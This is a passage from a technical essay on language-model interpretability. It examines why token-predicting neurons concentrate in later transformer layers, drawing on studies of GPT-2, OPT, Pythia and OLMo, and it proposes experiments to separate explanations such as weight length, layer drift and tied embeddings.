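After the last MLP block, only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding remain, so a neuron in that block can affect the output only by changing the logits directly or by changing the scale s. An earlier neuron can also affect the output by changing the inputs to later blocks.

Gurnee and colleagues describe such a case in GPT-2 Medium. Attention heads often attend mostly to a marker at the beginning of the text. This nearly switches a head off, because the vector it copies from the marker is very short. For the median head, that vector is about a nineteenth as long as those it copies from other tokens. Neuron 3594 of layer 4 controls how much a head in layer 5 attends to the marker. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution from the head's input, the head attended less to the marker and wrote a longer vector. Projecting the neuron's output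 weights onto the vocabulary does not reveal this function.

The difference in reach follows from the architecture and doesn't need to be measured. It explains why a vocabulary projection describes a last-layer neuron more fully than an early one, but not why the projection should have a sharp peak. A last-layer neuron could just as well shift half the vocabulary, as partition neurons do, or adjust every token according to its frequency.

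The restriction applies strictly only to the last layer, but something similar seems to hold in practice for much of the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B as it processed ten maths problems, and recorded the largest relative change in each later layer's contribution. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's output. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top.

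So the second half of this model seems to work mostly on the current prediction, even though its layers could also write information for later layers to use. The change comes around the middle, which is also where prediction neurons start to become common in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia. That match is only suggestive, because it compares different models and rests on a narrow sample of text. The cause could also run the other way, with later layers responding less to late neurons because those neurons write mainly in output directions.

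### Waiting for the context

A neuron can favour a token only after the information that determines that token has reached the neuron's position. In the apple-tree prompt, information about the apple seems to arrive in layer 26. The " an" neuron is in layer 31, and an identical neuron in layer 10 would not have had that information.

But some next tokens hardly depend on context. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either on or off. In the first half of the network, they looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to between one and five tokens regardless of what came before. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of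 its activations.

Neurons that promote plausible next tokens evidently exist in early layers. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, including one in layer 5 that fires on " weather" and its variants. Its output weights promote " patterns" and " conditions", which often follow " weather". It needs only the current token, which is available from the start. The researchers read this effect from the weights and didn't measure how often those words came next.

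Late neurons that complete short phrases are harder to explain this way. In GPT-2 Large, Neo and colleagues list a " together" neuron in layer 31 and a head that is active when a sentence begins with "Taken together". The head is number 123 of the model's 720, which puts it in layer 6 if the heads are numbered layer by layer, with 20 in each. By the same numbering, the two heads they list for the " number" neuron, also in layer 31, would be in layers 25 and 27. The model therefore seems to detect "Taken together" about 25 layers before the neuron acts on it.

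The explanation can account for this if the neuron serves several contexts. A " together" neuron in layer 7 could complete "Taken together" but would miss any context that the heads detect only in layer 28. A single late neuron can respond in all of these contexts. If this is right, neurons that respond to a single fixed phrase should tend to be in earlier layers than neurons that promote the same token in many contexts. Neo and colleagues examined only the last five layers, so this can't be tested with their data.

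### Predictions in other directions

Congruence compares a neuron's output weights with the directions that represent tokens at the end of the network. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues introduced a method that allows for different directions in earlier layers. For each layer, they learn a matrix A and a vector b, and read the residual stream h as

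tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

The vector b approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix A maps the layer's directions to those of the final layer. A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. Training then adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the model, including its unembedding, stays fixed.

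The correction matters a lot in some models. On one text, the tuned lens gives interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens gives none. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returns the input token in more than half of the layers.

The researchers also averaged each lens's predictions over many positions and compared the result with the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average was 4 to 5 bits away, so the lens consistently favoured the wrong tokens. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which differ greatly in size, were only 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias than the logit lens.

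The directions seem to change gradually from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which describe how the entries of the residual stream vary together. Two entries that take extreme values from layer 4 dominate the comparison. Without them, the similarity between layers falls steadily with distance. A lens trained on one layer also works on nearby layers with little loss. But the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, so even a fairly late layer may not use quite the same directions as the output.

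The same correction can apply to a neuron. If a neuron adds a·w to the stream, the lens turns this into a·A·w, which suggests a learned version of congruence:

learned congruence = ⟨A·w, u_t⟩

Suppose a neuron's output weights are (1, 0) and the unembedding vector of " an" is (0, 1), so the ordinary congruence is 0. If the lens for that layer maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), the learned congruence is 1, and the neuron looks like an " an" neuron that the ordinary congruence did not identify.

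But the model doesn't apply A before its own unembedding. The vector (1, 0) stays as it is unless a later block responds to it, so the neuron has no direct effect on the logit of " an". The ordinary score therefore measures direct effects correctly. It misses neurons that contribute to a prediction through later layers.

Drift is also unlikely to explain all of the late clustering. Even with a learned lens for each layer, predictions in the Pythia models improve with depth, so the early layers don't already contain the finished prediction in a different form. Belrose and colleagues measured drift on whole residual streams, so how many individual neurons it hides still has to be inferred.

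### Longer vectors in later layers

The norm of the residual stream grows as it passes through the network. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. The outputs of the MLP blocks grow at the same rate. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the stream's norm grows by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed in GPT-2 Small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

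One reason for late blocks to write longer vectors is that adding the same vector changes the direction of the residual stream less when the stream is long than when it is short. But in Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the blocks' outputs shrink relative to the stream around the middle layers and grow relative to it again only in the last few.

If the growth comes from longer output weights, it inflates congruence. Suppose the unembedding vector of " an" has length 2:

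| Invented neuron | Length of output weights | Cosine with " an" | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.6 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Late | 3 | 0.3 | 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 |

The early and late neurons align equally well with " an", but the late one scores three times as high. It also scores higher than the middle neuron, which aligns twice as well with the token. The late neuron's score is not wrong, because at equal activations it does have the largest direct effect on the logit, but the score can't be used to show that late neurons align better with tokens.

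An MLP's output can be longer because its output weights are longer, because more neurons fire, or because the same neurons fire more strongly. The last two don't change congruence. In GPT-2 XL, the lengths of the MLP weights don't rise at the same rate as those of the outputs, but the share of active neurons rises exponentially, at least between layers 5 and about 20.

The evidence that output weights are longer in later layers comes from *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture. The weights grew clearly with depth in GPT-2 Small and Medium, but much less in Large and XL. Neo and colleagues plotted the best neuron for each token in GPT-2 Large, so length probably explains less of their result than the trend in the smaller models suggests. Length could still contribute, because a few neurons with long output weights can be the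 best neurons for many tokens without much affecting the size of the layer's whole weight matrix.

The length of a neuron's output weights can't have produced the depth profiles of GPT-2 Medium or OLMo-2, because those profiles use skew and kurtosis, which don't depend on length. Length also can't have affected the 2020 agreement test by Geva and colleagues, since lengthening a neuron's output weights doesn't change which word ranks first.

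Their other 2020 result, that 97 of the 100 neurons with the highest top probability were in layers 11 to 16, is less secure because top probability also depends on the length of a neuron's output vector. For example, softmax turns scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the vector were three times as long, the scores would be 6 and 3, and the top probability would rise to 95%.

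### Tied embeddings and the current token

In a model with tied embeddings, an early neuron may match a token's vector only because it adds detail about that token as an input. Many neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 Medium may do this.

Voita and colleagues found that more than 80% of the token detectors in OPT have output weights that point away from the tokens that activate them. The neuron that fires on " weather" promotes " patterns" and suppresses " weather". A neuron in layer 10 that fires on " school" promotes " district" and suppresses " school", " schools" and "School". Voita and colleagues conclude that the model removes information about the current token while building a representation of the next one.

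With tied embeddings, a vocabulary projection can't distinguish this from lowering the chance that the word is repeated. In either case, a search for the highest positive score would list the " weather" neuron under " patterns", and a classification by skew might call it a suppression neuron. Neurons that handle the current token are mostly in early layers, so counting them by mistake would add token-aligned neurons there and make the late clustering look weaker.

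Gurnee and colleagues' check on Pythia is also evidence against tied embeddings as the cause. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the average cosine between a token's input vector and its output vector in Pythia-2.8B is −0.001. A neuron that writes a token's input vector therefore scores close to zero in the vocabulary projection, yet Pythia's depth profile is largely the same as GPT-2's.

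Tying may still affect how the early layers work. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied matrices with the separate input and output matrices of similar models. They first fitted a linear map between each pair, then measured the average cosine between the two vectors for the same token:

| Tied model | Untied model | Cosine with output vectors | Cosine with input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 |
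| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 |

The shared vectors are therefore closer to output vectors than to input vectors. The researchers trace this bias to the start of training, when the shared matrix receives much larger gradients (which determine how training changes the weights) from the output side than from the input side. When they scaled up the gradients from the input side, the bias shrank.

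The early layers of the tied OLMo-1B are no more compatible with the output than those of the untied version, even though the tied model starts from output-like vectors. At the input, the tuned lens's prediction is about 9.2 bits from the final one in the tied version, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied version, and a gap persists through the early layers. The two versions also had different training data, so tying may not be the only cause of the gap.

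Tied embeddings raise another problem for raw dot products. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the token embeddings of dozens of open models. The embeddings are nearly orthogonal in one group of models, while in another the average cosine between them is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second group have tied embeddings, although a few tied models belong to the first.

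When the vectors share a direction, Neo and colleagues' uncentred score can be too high for neurons that write along it. Skew and kurtosis avoid this by subtracting the neuron's average score, which for dot products has the same effect as centring the vectors. Repeating the GPT-2 Large plot with centred vectors would show whether any of the late neurons appear there because of a shared direction.

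### Why the depth profiles differ

These distinctions help reconcile results that seem to conflict:

| Study and model | What the researchers measured | Does a neuron's length matter? | Where the values are highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues (2020), Wikipedia model | Whether a neuron's top word comes next | No | Layers 11 to 16 of 16 |
| Neo and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | The best neuron for each token | Yes | Later layers |
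| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium | Skew and kurtosis of cosines | No | Prediction neurons in the second half, suppression neurons at the very end |
| Gerstner and Schütze, OLMo-7B | Neurons with extremely high kurtosis | No | Final layers |
| Avrahamy and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | Median kurtosis of each layer | No | Layers 15 to 20 of 32, and the final layers |

The results for GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium can both be true of the same model. For example, a model could have 200 prediction neurons in layer 20, each with a congruence of 5 with its token, and only 50 in layer 23, each with a congruence of 6, alongside 500 suppression neurons. Prediction neurons would be most common in layer 20, and layer 23 would be mainly suppressive. Yet for any token that both layers promote, the best neuron would be in layer 23. A plot of the best neurons would not show the suppression neurons.

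Lad and colleagues also counted both kinds of neuron in GPT-2 Large. They report that the number of prediction neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the layers. In this 36-layer model, that would be around layer 30, just before the five layers that Neo and colleagues chose.

Suppression neurons may come last because the predictions they correct are not available earlier. For example, a neuron can correct an overconfident prediction of a year only after other neurons have made that prediction. This explanation is inferred from the suppression neurons' position and the texts on which they fire.

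The middle peak in OLMo-2 is harder to explain, even though a median and a count of extreme neurons can vary differently across layers. It can't have been caused by longer output weights or by the last layer having no later layers to influence. But the peak begins near the depth where layers in Llama 3.1 70B stop having much influence on one another, so it may mark where the model starts to form its output. Confirming this would require both measurements on the same model.

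A layer's median kurtosis can also reflect neurons that never fire. In some early layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens. A ReLU neuron that never fires gets no training signal for its output weights, so these may stay close to random and have low kurtosis. We could infer little about the active neurons from a low median in such a layer. Gated models like OLMo-2 rarely switch a neuron off completely, so this problem matters more for comparisons with older models.

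### Controls that would separate the explanations

The effect of length is the easiest to test. For each layer, one can draw random vectors with the same lengths as the neurons' output weights and find each vector's highest congruence with any token. If GPT-2 Large's 50,257 token vectors pointed in unrelated directions in its 1,280-dimensional space, a random vector's highest cosine with any of them would be about 0.12. With output weights of length 3 and token vectors of length 2, that gives a congruence of about 0.7, which is higher than that of the well-aligned early neuron in the example above. Real token vectors are related, so the test should use the model's own token vectors. If late neurons exceed their random baseline by more than early neurons exceed theirs, length isn't the whole explanation.

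To test for drift, one could compute learned congruence in every layer, again with random vectors for comparison because A changes lengths as well as directions. If the middle layers then scored about as high as the late ones, the ordinary score would have been missing many neurons. A high learned congruence could still be misleading, because the lens is trained to match the final output and may perform some of the later layers' computation. For example, if " an" often comes up later in texts about apples, the lens may turn an apple direction into an " an" direction. Belrose and colleagues partly address this by removing from the model the directions that most influence the lens. These directions tended to have a large influence on the model's output too, but the test doesn't isolate single neurons.

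Comparing the depth profiles of the two OLMo-1B versions would be a similar check on tied embeddings. It would show whether the tied version has more token-aligned neurons in its early layers, and whether those neurons respond to the same token they appear to promote.

One could test whether these neurons are in late layers because the information they depend on isn't available earlier. The test would be to train a classifier on the residual stream at each earlier layer to predict whether, say, the " together" neuron will fire in layer 31. If the classifier were already accurate at layer 8, the neuron's position would need another explanation. If accuracy rose only around layer 28, the neuron could not be in a much earlier layer.

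Ablating the neurons would show how they affect the output. This means replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in its token's logit twice, once with the later layers free to respond and once with their outputs held at their original values. The second measurement gives the direct effect. If ablating an early neuron lowers the logit only in the first measurement, the neuron works through later layers. If ablation lowers the logit only in the second, the neuron has a direct effect, but later layers compensate for its loss.

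The first-layer ablations by Nandan and colleagues suggest that removing early neurons can damage predictions of every kind, so the measure has to be specific to the token. One should compare the favoured token's logit with those of other plausible tokens on texts where the neuron fires, and repeat the test with random neurons from the same layer.
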